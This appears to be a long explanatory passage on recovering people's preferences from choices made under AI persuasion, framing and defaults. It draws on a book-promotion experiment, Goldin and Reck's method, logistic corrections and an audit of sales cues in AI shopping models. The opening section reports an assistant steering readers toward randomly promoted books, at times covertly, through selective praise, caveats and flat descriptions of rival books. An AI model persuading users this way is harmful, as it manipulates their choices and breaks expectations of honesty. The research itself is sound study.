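The assistant praised the promoted books and played down the others. Salvi and colleagues classified its tactics in every conversation where it argued, and compared how often it used each for promoted and unpromoted books. In the chat where it argued openly and there were no labels, it used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for promoted books, and linked them to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. It added caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Plainly false praise was rare. Descriptions of promoted books were on average 67 words longer and used more confident language.

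People were most likely to choose a promoted book when the assistant had added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Linking the promoted book to the reader's tastes and using confident language were also associated with success, but less strongly. A narrower measure of confidence, which counted only words expressing certainty, had no clear relationship with people's choices. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. For example, an assistant may have tailored its pitch more when readers described their tastes in detail, and those readers may have been easier to please.

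If the correlations are causal, a bookseller should be careful when inferring preferences from rejected books as well as chosen ones. A reader who rejected four books may have known little about them except that the assistant sounded unenthusiastic.

The assistant's users were also satisfied, rating their experience 4.16 on average on a five-point scale, both in the chat that argued and in the chat that only placed promoted books first. Search averaged 3.85. People liked using a chat assistant, but their ratings didn't show whether it had steered them. A company that saw high acceptance and satisfaction would probably conclude that its recommendations were good, even though the assistant in this study promoted books at random.

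### Did the persuaded readers want their books?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a $1 bonus instead. The researchers then told them about the experiment and which books it had promoted, and let them decide again. If the assistant had talked people into books they did not want, more of them should have taken the bonus.

| | Kept the book | Kept it after being told | Keepers who then switched to cash |
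|---|---|---|---|
| Search, promoted books first | 33.1% | 31.8% | 8% |
| Chat, promoted books first | 30.3% | 27.0% | 11% |
| Chat that argued for them | 37.6% | 32.4% | 17% |
| Chat that argued, with label and warning | 38.8% | 33.8% | 15% |
| Chat that argued covertly | 38.2% | 33.0% | 16% |

People in the arguing chats kept their books at least as often as the others, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. After the researchers told them about the promotion, only about five percentage points fewer kept their books.

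Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant created "genuine conviction". In their view, the arguments made people like the promoted books, and most still liked them after learning why the assistant had recommended them. Other answers support this view. People in the arguing chat were about as confident as people in the other groups that their book was a good fit, and about as likely to say they would read it within a month. These results don't settle whether a liking created by an assistant counts as a person's own preference.

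Alternatively, the test may have been too weak to show regret. Most people in every group took the dollar, including people nobody had tried to persuade, even though the books cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot with a $2 bonus, almost everyone took the cash. Many participants seem to have cared little about which book they got, so they would have had little to regret.

The results also cover everyone in each group, not just the people the assistant persuaded. Only about 34 of every 100 people in the arguing chat chose a promoted book because of the arguments. If those 34 had been ten percentage points less likely to keep their books, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only 3.4 points, about the size of the standard error. The arguments may also have made the other buyers of promoted books keener to keep them, which would hide regret among the persuaded.

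Still, the test rules out widespread regret. If none of the persuaded participants had kept their books and everyone else had behaved like people in the chat without arguments, about 20% of the group would have kept a book, but 38% did.

More fundamentally, the test compared the chosen book with a dollar, not with the book the person would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a reader would value one novel at $1.80 and another at $1.30, and the assistant persuades her to take the second. She will keep it when offered a dollar, although she would have been happier with the first. To detect this kind of mistake, the researchers could have let people exchange their book for another on the list.

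Participants also made the decision shortly after reading the assistant's descriptions and before reading the book. If the assistant had convinced someone that a dull novel was gripping, she would want to keep it for the same mistaken reason she chose it. The researchers have no later verdicts because logistical problems kept them from supplying the eBooks, so they paid participants the retail price instead.

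The decisions people made after the researchers revealed the promotion are more informative, because people then knew that the praise had not depended on the book's quality. The five-point drop looks small because most participants had already taken the dollar. Among those who had kept a book in the arguing chat, 26 of 152, or about one in six, now gave it up, and five people switched the other way. But some of those who gave up their books may have done so because they were annoyed at being manipulated, not because they had changed their minds about the book. The share of people keeping a book also fell by 3.2 points in the chat that placed promoted books first without arguing for them. The drop in the arguing chat was only about two points larger, which is within the margin of error.

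The evidence supports a modest version of the first reading. Most people who kept a book thought it was worth more than a dollar, even after learning how the assistant had chosen what to praise. The experiment does not show that they preferred it to the book they would have picked without the arguments.

### Persuasion by true information

An acceptance can be due to persuasion and still match what the person wants. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use "persuasion" both for messages that inform people and for messages that only push them. They describe a South African experiment in which the picture on a lender's letter had a large effect on how many people took out a loan. A push may explain that result, since the picture presumably told people little about the loan.

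The persuasion rates do not distinguish truthful persuasion from misleading persuasion. Suppose the phone company tests two messages, and each raises the uptake of plan A from 30% to 60%. The reverse persuasion rate is 50% for both. The first message truthfully describes the plan's rural coverage, and the plan suits 27 of the 30 extra customers per 100. The second falsely claims that most customers choose plan A, and the plan suits only 12 of the 30. If the company ignored every acceptance due to persuasion, it would discard 27 good matches and three bad ones in the first case. In the second, 18 of the 30 acceptances it discarded would be misleading.

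In the eBook experiment, the researchers picked the promoted books at random, so the assistant's choice of which book to praise carried no information about quality or fit. The descriptions could still contain useful facts. For example, a participant might have learned from a long description that a novel was set in her home town, which could be a good reason to choose it. But she would have learned much less about the other four books, any of which might have suited her better.

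A large effect on behaviour also does not show that a message informed people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. The researchers compared several models and styles of persuasion. The versions that taught people more also changed their attitudes more, but did not produce more signatures. If shopping works the same way, a company that picks the message that gets the most acceptances will not necessarily pick the one that tells its customers the most.

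## How can preferences be recovered by varying the presentation?

If the phone company's assistant recommends plan A to everyone, some customers accept because they prefer plan A, and others because they would take any plan it recommended. The company can separate the two groups by recommending plan A to a random half of its customers and plan B to the rest. Customers who reject the recommendation are the most informative, because the advice cannot explain their choice. From their choices, the company can estimate what customers prefer when the advice doesn't sway them, and a range for the share of all customers who prefer each plan. The reverse persuasion rate measures how many acceptances a message caused, but not what the people it persuaded would prefer.

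### Learning from people who go against the frame

Goldin and Reck developed this method for choices between two options. In their hypothetical example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in, and 65% do when they must opt out. The method makes four assumptions:

1. The frame does not change what people prefer. A customer's wish to keep her data private is the same under either policy.
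2. Chance decides who sees which frame, so the two groups are alike on average.
3. People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Nobody shares her data only when she has to opt in.

A customer who consents under the opt-in policy does so even though refusal is the default. By the fourth assumption, she would also consent under the opt-out policy, where consent is the default. She is therefore a consistent chooser, someone who would pick the same option under both frames. By the third assumption, she prefers to consent. These customers are 40% of the total. By the same reasoning, the 35% who refuse under the opt-out policy prefer to refuse.

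Because the groups are alike, the company can add the two shares to find that 75% of customers are consistent choosers. Of those, 53% (40 ÷ 75) prefer to consent. The other 25% of customers go along with the default. The company doesn't have to observe the same person under both frames, which is useful because seeing one frame can affect how people respond to the other.

The same calculation works for AI advice. Suppose the phone company's experiment gives these results:

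| | Assistant recommends A | Assistant recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 70% | 45% |
| Choose B | 30% | 55% |

Here 45% of customers choose plan A when the assistant recommends plan B, and 30% choose plan B when it recommends plan A. So 75% are consistent choosers, and 60% of those (45 ÷ 75) prefer plan A. The remaining 25% take whichever plan the assistant recommends.

If the assumptions hold, a rejection reveals what an individual customer prefers, but an acceptance does not. Of every 70 customers who accept plan A, 45 would have chosen it even if the assistant had recommended plan B, and the company can't tell which ones.

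Averaging the two groups would put support for plan A at 57.5%, rather than the 60% found among consistent choosers. The average is closer to 50% because the customers who follow the advice split evenly between the plans. Goldin and Reck point out that randomly giving voters one of two wordings in a referendum would also move the result towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needed a two-thirds majority.

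Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) extends the method to more than two options if they have a natural order, such as small, medium and large plans. The company treats the choice as two questions: whether a customer wants more than the small plan, and whether she wants the large one. Suppose 50% choose the small plan and 20% the large one when the assistant recommends the small plan, and 30% choose the small plan and 40% the large one when it recommends the large plan. On the first question, 50% go above the small plan against the advice and 30% choose the small plan against the advice, so 63% of the consistent choosers (50 ÷ 80) want more than the small plan. On the second, 20% choose the large plan against the advice and 60% choose a smaller plan against the advice, so 25% of the consistent choosers (20 ÷ 80) want the large plan.

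### What do the other customers prefer?

The experiment does not show which plan the 25% who follow the advice prefer. If they all prefer plan B, 45% of all customers prefer plan A. If they all prefer plan A, 70% do. The share of all customers who prefer plan A therefore lies between the two observed shares, and this range is narrower when the advice sways fewer people.

Someone who thinks that these customers have no settled preference, like the buyer with no exact price in mind for a hat, might be content to know what the consistent choosers want. But a company deciding which plan to offer everyone also needs an estimate for the inconsistent ones.

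The simplest estimate, that 60% of all customers prefer plan A, assumes that the two kinds of customer have the same preferences. This is often unlikely, because customers with a lot at stake have more reason to work out which plan they want and to ignore the advice. If those who prefer plan A care a great deal about getting it and those who prefer plan B hardly care, plan A's supporters will be over-represented among the consistent choosers.

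The company can improve the estimate by adjusting for differences it can observe. In this invented example, half of the customers are heavy data users and half are light users, and the two groups together produce the results above.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A when the assistant recommends A | 80% | 60% |
| Choose A when the assistant recommends B | 70% | 20% |
| Consistent choosers | 90% | 60% |
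| Consistent choosers who prefer A | 78% | 33% |

If customers who follow the advice have the same preferences as consistent choosers with similar data use, 56% of all customers prefer plan A, instead of 60%. The estimate falls because light users are more likely to follow the advice and less likely to prefer plan A. The new estimate will still be wrong if customers within each group differ in ways the company hasn't measured. For example, light users who know little about phones might be easier to sway and more likely to want a simple plan.

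Another approach is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this a "decision quality instrument". Examples are time pressure and asking people to memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. In their privacy example, an instrument that makes people choose more carefully raises consent from 40% to 45% under opt-in and lowers it from 65% to 50% under opt-out. Consistent choosers then make up 95% of customers instead of 75%. Only a quarter of the additional consistent choosers prefer to consent, so the share of all consistent choosers who prefer to consent falls from an apparent majority of 53% to 47%.

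The phone company could give some customers a countdown timer and let others take as long as they like. Suppose the results above came from customers with the timer. Without it, 60% choose plan A when the assistant recommends it and 50% when it recommends plan B. So 50% of customers now consistently choose plan A, and 40% consistently choose plan B. Of the 15 customers per 100 who are consistent only without the timer, just 5 prefer plan A. The limits on the share of all customers who prefer plan A also narrow, from 45–70% to 50–60%.

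Such estimates need a lot of data. With 1,000 customers in each group, the formulas in Goldin and Reck's appendix give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for the original 60%, but about 22 points for the estimate that one-third of newly consistent customers prefer plan A.

The instrument must not make anyone easier to sway, but extra time might do that if the assistant gives arguments, because a hurried customer may ignore a long explanation that would have persuaded her. The company could instead vary the strength of the wording, from "definitely A" through "perhaps A" and "perhaps B" to "definitely B". The appendix treats the strength of a frame as an instrument if a stronger push towards an option never makes anyone less likely to choose it. This condition is doubtful for confidence cues, since some reflective people find moderate confidence more convincing than certainty.

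### An application to pensions

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees joined the company pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Of 4,185 employees hired under the old policy, 49.1% joined, compared with 85.9% of 5,702 hired under the new one. By the same calculation, 63.2% were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

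The estimate for all employees depends on what one assumes about those who followed the default.

| Assumption | Employees swayed by the default who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| The default may push some people the opposite way | 0–100% | 35–100% |
| The four basic assumptions | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Also, consistent choosers are at least as likely to prefer enrolling | 0–78% | 49–78% |
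| Also, employees of similar pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences, swayed or not | 71% | 75% |
| Also, within those groups, people follow the default because they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

The last three rows are alternatives, each added to the basic four. Under the last two, the share of employees who prefer to enrol is well above half, although the two explain the default effect differently. Goldin and Reck also found good reason to think that consistent choosers were more likely than other employees to prefer enrolling. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling than the lower earners.

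The firm did not assign employees to the two policies at random, so the method relies on people hired before and after the change being similar. The two groups were broadly alike, but later hires were somewhat younger and less well paid. Goldin and Reck had no decision quality instrument, but they suggest that a firm could create one by giving randomly chosen employees financial counselling or a simpler way to choose.

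They did find some support for their estimates in how long employees stayed. Employees could keep the firm's contributions only after two years, so those who expected to leave sooner had less reason to enroll. Groups whose members more often stayed for two years were more likely to prefer enrolling, which suggests that the estimates reflect employees' circumstances and not just a bias that the method missed.

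### Customers who do the opposite of what the assistant says

The assumption that AI advice pushes everyone in the same direction may not hold. Some people react against being told what to do, which psychologists call reactance. A customer who ignores the assistant causes no problem, since she picks the same plan whatever it recommends. The assumption fails for customers who pick whichever plan the assistant doesn't recommend. The method counts them as consistent choosers, half for each plan, which moves the estimate towards 50%.

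Suppose 10% of the phone company's customers behave this way. The same results, 70% and 45%, would then come from 35% who always choose plan A, 20% who always choose plan B, 35% who follow the advice and 10% who do the opposite. The share of consistent choosers who prefer plan A would be 64% instead of 60%. The share of all customers who prefer it could be anywhere from 35% to 80%. If the company doesn't know how many customers do the opposite, it can conclude only that at least 15% prefer plan A.

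Reactance can hide which plan most customers prefer. If 20% of customers always choose plan A, 40% follow the advice and 40% do the opposite, then 60% will choose plan A whichever plan the assistant recommends. Yet the other 80% could all prefer plan B.

The company can partly test for this by looking at subgroups, such as customers who say they distrust AI. If recommending plan A makes any group less likely to choose it, the advice does not push everyone the same way. In the pension data, automatic enrolment raised participation in every group that Goldin and Reck examined. But a group can pass this test even if some members do the opposite of the advice, as long as more members follow it.

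Much of the aversion to AI in earlier experiments would not violate the assumption. People who gave an algorithm's advice little weight mostly kept their own answers, and presumably would have kept them if the advice had been different. Reactance strong enough to reverse a choice would violate it. That problem is narrower, though a company whose assistant pushes one plan hard may see more of it.

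### Mistakes that appear under both frames

A customer may choose the same plan under both recommendations and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose many customers underestimate how much data they use, so they choose the small plan whatever the assistant recommends and then pay for extra data every month. The method would count them all as preferring the small plan.

Goldin and Reck discuss a similar problem with pensions. Some employees may refuse to enrol under either default because they give too much weight to money they can spend today. Comparing choices under the two defaults can't reveal this bias, because it affects both. The company would have to vary the cause of the mistake as well, for example by showing a random half of its customers how much data they used last year.

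Another part of the presentation can favour the same option in both groups. *Impressionable Rational Choice* (2022) argues that Goldin and Reck's method requires the two frames to be mirror images. If plan A is at the top of the list in both groups, a customer who stops at the first acceptable plan may choose it in either group even if she prefers plan B. The frames also aren't mirror images if an assistant says "definitely A" to one group and "I think B" to the other, because it recommends A more confidently.

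The company can deal with this by swapping everything together, so that whichever plan is recommended is also listed first and described with the same confidence. Goldin and Reck's appendix allows for such combinations, provided that each part of the presentation pushes people the same way whatever the other parts are. Matching versions are harder to produce with an assistant that writes its own text, since it may describe one plan more persuasively than the other, but fixed templates would avoid this problem.

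*Impressionable Rational Choice* also offers a way to test whether people's consistent choices can reveal a preference. Suppose a customer chooses plan A over plan B under both of two mirrored recommendations, and likewise chooses B over C. If she also chooses C over A under both recommendations, her choices form a cycle and cannot all reflect a ranking, so something other than the recommendation must be affecting them. Unlike Goldin and Reck's basic method, this test requires several choices from the same person.

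### When the advice contains information

If employees take a default as advice about whether to enrol, it may change which option they expect to be better for them. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened at the pension firm, which enrolled people automatically at a contribution of 3% of salary. If employees had thought the firm was recommending that rate, those it had not enrolled automatically might have moved their own contributions to 3%, but they did not.

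If an AI assistant knows which plan has better coverage near each customer's home, a customer who would accept whichever plan it recommends may be sensibly deferring to its advice.

Customers who ignore such an assistant could be the ones who choose worse. They may know their needs well, or they may be overconfident, like the national security professionals who gave advice little weight. If overconfidence is common, the company would be generalising from its least well-informed customers, because the choices of consistent choosers would be poor evidence of what they would want if they knew the facts.

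Recommending plans at random also removes the information that makes the advice worth following. The assistant will recommend to some customers a plan it rates as worse for them. The company could include only customers for whom the assistant rates the two plans about equally, but the results would then apply only to those customers. It could also show everyone the coverage and price of both plans before varying only the recommendation. Customers would then have less reason to defer to the assistant, so a change in their choices would be better evidence that the recommendation itself had swayed them.

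### Other ways to interpret conflicting choices

A more cautious approach is not to infer an underlying preference from a person's conflicting choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count one option as better for someone than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If a customer takes whichever plan the assistant recommends, neither plan counts as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these judgements never form a cycle, such as A being better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

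The approach cannot determine the preferences of customers whom advice sways. This limitation may matter less in practice than it seems. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* tested two approaches that likewise assume no theory of how people decide, and found that they usually left little ambiguity in standard laboratory and field data. The approach also requires observations of the same person under different frames.

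Bernheim and Rangel suggest resolving some conflicts by discarding choices people made without understanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, and nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. A phone company could similarly discard any acceptance that came after its assistant misstated the price. This requires evidence besides the choice, such as a record of what the assistant said.

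They are wary of simply counting which option someone chooses more often, because the presentation that people understand best may be an unusual one. With AI advice, the count would also depend on what the company chose to recommend. If the assistant recommended plan A nine times out of ten, a customer who always followed it would seem to strongly prefer plan A.

Too little variation in the recommendations causes a similar problem for Bernheim and Rangel's own rule. If the assistant has only recommended plan A and a customer has always accepted, she has never chosen plan B when plan A was available, so the rule counts plan A as better for her. *Impressionable Rational Choice* makes this criticism using a pension plan that is always the default.

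Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, instead start from a theory of how the frame distorts choices and work backwards to the preferences that could have produced those choices. Fitting such a theory to a company's existing records raises further problems. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, show that whether varying the presentation can reveal a preference depends on how people decide, so even an ideal experiment may not be enough.

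In one of their examples, a person is satisfied with either of her two favourite options and takes whichever comes first. Suppose a customer ranks four plans C, A, B, D, from best to worst. She takes plan A if the list is in alphabetical order and plan C if the company reverses it. By also varying which plans are available, the company can learn that A and C are her two favourites, but it can't learn from any order which of them she likes better.

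Now suppose she looks at the second page of a list only if no plan on the first page is available, and always picks the best plan on the page she is looking at. With plans A and B on the first page and C and D on the second, the company can learn that she prefers A to B and C to D. If it then puts A and D on the first page, it can learn that she prefers A to D and C to B. It now knows that A and C are her two favourites. If it puts both on the first page, her choice will show which she prefers.

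For people who search this way, Benkert and Netzer prove that two or three different first pages are enough to find the best two-page layout, however many plans there are. For some other ways of deciding, the number of presentations required can grow as fast as the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four plans and more than 3.6 million for ten.

A customer who accepts every recommendation is as hard to learn about as one who always takes the default or one who stops at the first satisfactory plan. However often the company varies the assistant's advice, her choices will only repeat it. To work out which kind of customer she is, the company needs evidence of how she decides, such as eye tracking or records of which pages she opened.

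## Can ordinary usage records be corrected without an experiment?

A phone company that runs no experiments still has records of what its assistant suggested, how it presented each suggestion and what customers did. The company can use these records to estimate how much the presentation raised acceptance, then subtract that amount. The correction can work if the assistant has presented equally suitable plans in different ways. It can be badly wrong if the assistant sounded surer about plans that suited customers better, because acceptances alone then can't show whether customers were responding to the wording or the plan.

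### Adding terms for the presentation

The usual approach is to fit a logistic model, which adds up the influences on a choice and converts the total into a probability:

total = match + wording + position + default

chance of acceptance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

The match term measures how well the plan fits the customer by multiplying each feature, such as price or data allowance, by a weight. The wording term is the amount added when the assistant says "definitely", the position term depends on the plan's place in the list, and the default term applies if the company has pre-selected the plan. The company chooses the weights and terms that best predict its recorded acceptances. It then sets the last three terms to zero to estimate how many customers would have accepted without those influences.

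Suppose the match is −0.4, confident wording adds 0.8, first place adds 0.6 and pre-selection adds 1.0. The total of 2.0 gives an 88% chance of acceptance, compared with 40% for the match alone. The same addition has the most effect on undecided customers. For example, confident wording raises a 50% chance to 69%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

The 40% depends on which presentation the company treats as neutral. Adding a constant to every match and subtracting it from every position term leaves the predictions unchanged, so analysts have to choose which term to set to zero. That choice doesn't affect comparisons between plans. But if the company treats plain wording as neutral, and customers read a plain answer as a confident one, the corrected figure will still include the effect of that perceived confidence.

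Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) work out in *Unidentified and Confounded?* when records are enough to separate match from position. Suppose plan A has always been first and plan B always second, and their totals are 1.0 and 0. The difference may come entirely from plan A being the better match, entirely from its being first, or from any mixture of the two. The company can tell only if some plan has appeared in both places. One plan seen in first and second and another seen in second and third are enough to link all three places, so the company doesn't need records of every plan in every place.

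Similar plans can also provide the link. If two plans have nearly the same price and data allowance but appeared in different places, the company can assume that customers value them about equally. In simulations by Hager and colleagues, models that used features this way recovered the true position effects even though no item changed place. But the more features a model includes, the harder it is to find two plans that are alike in all of them.

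### What choices would refute such a model?

*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) formalizes this approach. In the model, each customer assigns every plan a value, u. A recommendation, endorsement or best-seller label adds a nonnegative amount, v, which can differ between plans and customers. Each customer picks the plan with the highest total.

Some combinations of choices contradict the model. Under the model, a customer who picks plan C when the assistant recommends nothing can't pick plan A when it recommends only plan B, because raising the value of B cannot lift A above C. A company that sees only totals for all its customers can also test the model, as one of the paper's examples shows.

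| Plans recommended | Customers who choose plan A |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| B | 45% |
| C | 45% |
| B and C | 10% |

These figures don't fit the model, although they look plausible because plan A loses customers as its rivals gain recommendations. Recommending only B draws 25 of every 100 customers away from A, and so does recommending only C. Under the model, anyone who leaves when the assistant recommends both would also have left if it had recommended only the plan she moved to. At most 50 customers should therefore leave, but 60 do. The model also can't explain the results if A is recommended and 80% choose it when it is the only plan recommended, 65% when either B or C is recommended too, and 40% when all three are. At most 30 of every 100 customers should leave when B and C are both added, but 40 do. A company that finds such a pattern shouldn't subtract a separate amount for each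 recommendation, because the recommendations affect one another.

Cheung and Masatlioglu also have a simpler version that is easier to fit and closely related to the logistic model. Each plan has a weight, a recommendation increases the weight, and a plan's share of customers is its weight divided by the total. Suppose plans A, B and C have weights of 5, 3 and 2, so 50%, 30% and 20% of customers choose them. If recommending C adds 5 to its weight, the shares become 33%, 20% and 47%. The ratio of A to B is still 5 to 3, so this version would be wrong if recommending C took customers mainly from B, perhaps because B and C are both cheap.

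To estimate all the weights, the company needs to know what customers choose when the assistant recommends nothing and when it recommends each plan alone. If the assistant has always recommended plan A, the company can estimate only the sum u + v for that plan, not u and v separately.

Setting v to zero can also discard information. If customers know nothing about the plans, they value all of them equally until they see a recommendation. The corrected figures would then show no preference between plans, even if the assistant had correctly told each customer which one suited her.

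### How a correction can remove too much

In this invented example, an assistant recommends some plans confidently and hedges on others. The plans it recommends confidently suit customers more often. Customers accept 20% of hedged recommendations for plans that don't suit them. The acceptance rate rises by 50 percentage points if the plan suits the customer and by 15 points if the wording is confident.

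| | Confident suggestions | Hedged suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that suit the customer | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Starting acceptance | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Added because plans suit | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Added by confident wording | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 40% | 30 |

If the company ignores wording, it will attribute the whole 30-point difference to preference. If it adds a term for wording but has no measure of fit, it will estimate that confident wording adds 30 points, subtract them, and conclude that customers like the assistant's confident suggestions no better than its hedged ones. In fact, 55% of customers would have accepted the confident suggestions if the assistant had hedged them. Using log odds instead of percentage points would not solve the problem.

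The error can also hide the effect of wording. Suppose the assistant is most emphatic about the plans the company wants to sell, which suit 40% of customers, while its hedged suggestions suit 70%. Acceptance is then 55% for both, and the company would conclude that customers don't care how confident the assistant sounds.

The assistant chose its wording using information that the company's model lacks, which can bias the model's estimates. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. Hager and colleagues simulated the same problem with search results. They ranked results using 136 features, then gave only 100 of them to the model meant to correct the clicks. The model misestimated the effects of position, and its errors grew as the simulation shuffled the results less often. Giving more weight to results in positions where they rarely appeared reduced the errors but did not remove them,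 and it made no difference when the order never varied. A similar bias may explain why some studies without random ordering produced much higher estimates of the value of a hotel's position in a list than Ursu's did.

The company can avoid the error if it has an independent measure of which plans suit which customers. It can then compare confident and hedged suggestions that suit customers equally well.

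| | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accept when the plan suits them | 85% | 70% |
| Accept when it does not | 35% | 20% |

The difference is 15 points in both rows, which is the true effect of the wording. But this works only if the measure is accurate. If it misclassified one plan in five, the differences would be about 24 and 26 points, and the company would still attribute to the wording most of the extra acceptance that came from better plans.

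The other solution is to vary the wording of equally good suggestions. If the assistant hedged a random half of its confident suggestions, acceptance of that half would fall from 70% to 55%. Existing records sometimes contain such variation by accident. A software update may have changed the assistant's tone without changing its recommendations, much as the pension firm changed its default.

A fixed rule for choosing the wording can also help, but only if the company has kept the assistant's estimates of fit as well as the text of its suggestions. Suppose the assistant says "definitely" whenever it puts the chance of a good fit at 60% or more, and its estimates are accurate. Plans just above and just below that cutoff suit customers almost equally often, but acceptance would jump from about 50% just below it to 65% just above it. That jump is the effect of the wording, at least for plans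 near the cutoff.

### Can behaviour alone reveal preferences?

Even if the company knew exactly what a customer would do in every possible situation, it could not work out what she wants without assuming something about how she turns her preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They show that any set of preferences could produce the same behaviour, given some way of choosing.

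A customer who always takes the plan that the assistant recommends may prefer a different plan but believe that the assistant knows better. Her clicks are equally consistent with three stranger explanations. She may have no preferences and follow a fixed rule. She may choose perfectly and want whatever the assistant recommends simply because it was recommended. Or she may dislike every plan it recommends and always act against her own interests.

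Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, would make matters worse. Each of the strange explanations requires little more than a description of what the customer does. A realistic one also has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing a realistic explanation, so that she wants the opposite and chooses in the opposite way, makes it hardly any more complex. Their claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, and simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it. But the proof that any preferences can fit the behaviour doesn't depend on that conjecture or on how simplicity is measured.

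The result applies to experiments as well as records. Goldin and Reck's method, for example, assumes that consistent choosers pick what they prefer. Setting the wording term to zero assumes that the assistant's confident tone doesn't make customers want a plan more. Clicks can't confirm either assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions. A company could build these assumptions into its model, but people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and a person's account of her own values can change with the order of the questions.

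Another reply is to model particular errors that psychologists already understand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that she prefers the doughnut shop. The paper's model allows for people who plan to go to the café but give in when doughnuts are nearby, and gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. Most people would probably find this reasoning natural. When 120 participants read about similar walks by someone who had previously gone to the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or taking a detour to avoid it, as the best explanations.

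A probability of 59% is far from certain, so allowing for a known bias mainly keeps the company from being confidently wrong. The correction also requires an estimate of the bias among the company's own customers, which published averages, such as the one for defaults, can provide only roughly.

The company can't find the right model just by checking which one best predicts clicks. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. They also simulated inferences about Alice, who has nine days to finish a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that treated her as rational apart from random error gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the paper, while a model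 that allowed for procrastination never did.

It also helps to study decisions with a simple structure. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no choices without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For a phone customer, these might be switching to a bad plan and missing a good one. The paper shows that an observer can learn the exact trade-off even from people who do not choose optimally, and that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain. Doubtful cases show how much risk each person will take, whereas nearly everyone accepts an obviously good plan. The result is consistent with the impossibility proof because it can hold only if there are limits on how people err. The company could also use evidence other than choices, such as what customers later say about their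 plans.

### Putting a price on a cue

A wording term of 0.8 means little to most people. Dividing it by the effect of price converts it into money:

price-equivalent of a cue = push from the cue ÷ push from one euro off the price

If "definitely" adds 0.8 to the total and each euro off the monthly price adds 0.4, the word has the same effect as a discount of two euros a month. Ursu similarly expresses the effect of one place in Expedia's list as a price difference of $1.92.

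Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such prices in AI models that shop for customers. The models chose between two products with the same specifications, rating and price, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence until the model chose it only half the time. They varied which product had the sentence and which came first, and ran 113,472 trials. The table shows results for headphones with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

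| Extra sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 100% | 12.9% |
| A note about a printed serial number | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 72% | 22.3% |

The acceptance rates are a misleading measure of the cues' strength. At equal price, people accepted the option with the best-seller claim or the serial number nearly every time, but a 2% price difference was enough to cancel the serial number's effect. The statement that most buyers keep the product led to acceptance less often than the scarcity claim did, yet it offset a price difference about 14 times as large.

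Price-equivalents can also mislead, because a buyer who ignores prices will seem extremely easy to sway. Amazon's Nova Micro chose products with the strongest cues even when they cost more than twice as much. But when neither product had a cue and the only difference was that one cost 10% more, it chose the more expensive one 44% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Its price-equivalents therefore reflect its indifference to price more than the effect of the cues.

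The audit had no human participants, and a human version would have to work differently. The researchers could ask a model the same question many times without it remembering, but a person would soon notice that only the price was changing, so a company would have to show different prices to different customers. Half of them might choose the recommended plan at a premium of two euros because half would follow the assistant at any price and the other half never would. That result would not show that each customer valued the recommendation at two euros. Buecheler and colleagues warn of the same problem with models, because a model that always picks the first product will choose the cued one exactly half the time.

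Human customers also have their own budgets and tastes, whereas the models were choosing for an unspecified customer. Some people may take a higher price as a sign of quality. A true claim that 10,000 people bought a product may be useful information, so a cue's price-equivalent is not the amount a customer loses by following it.

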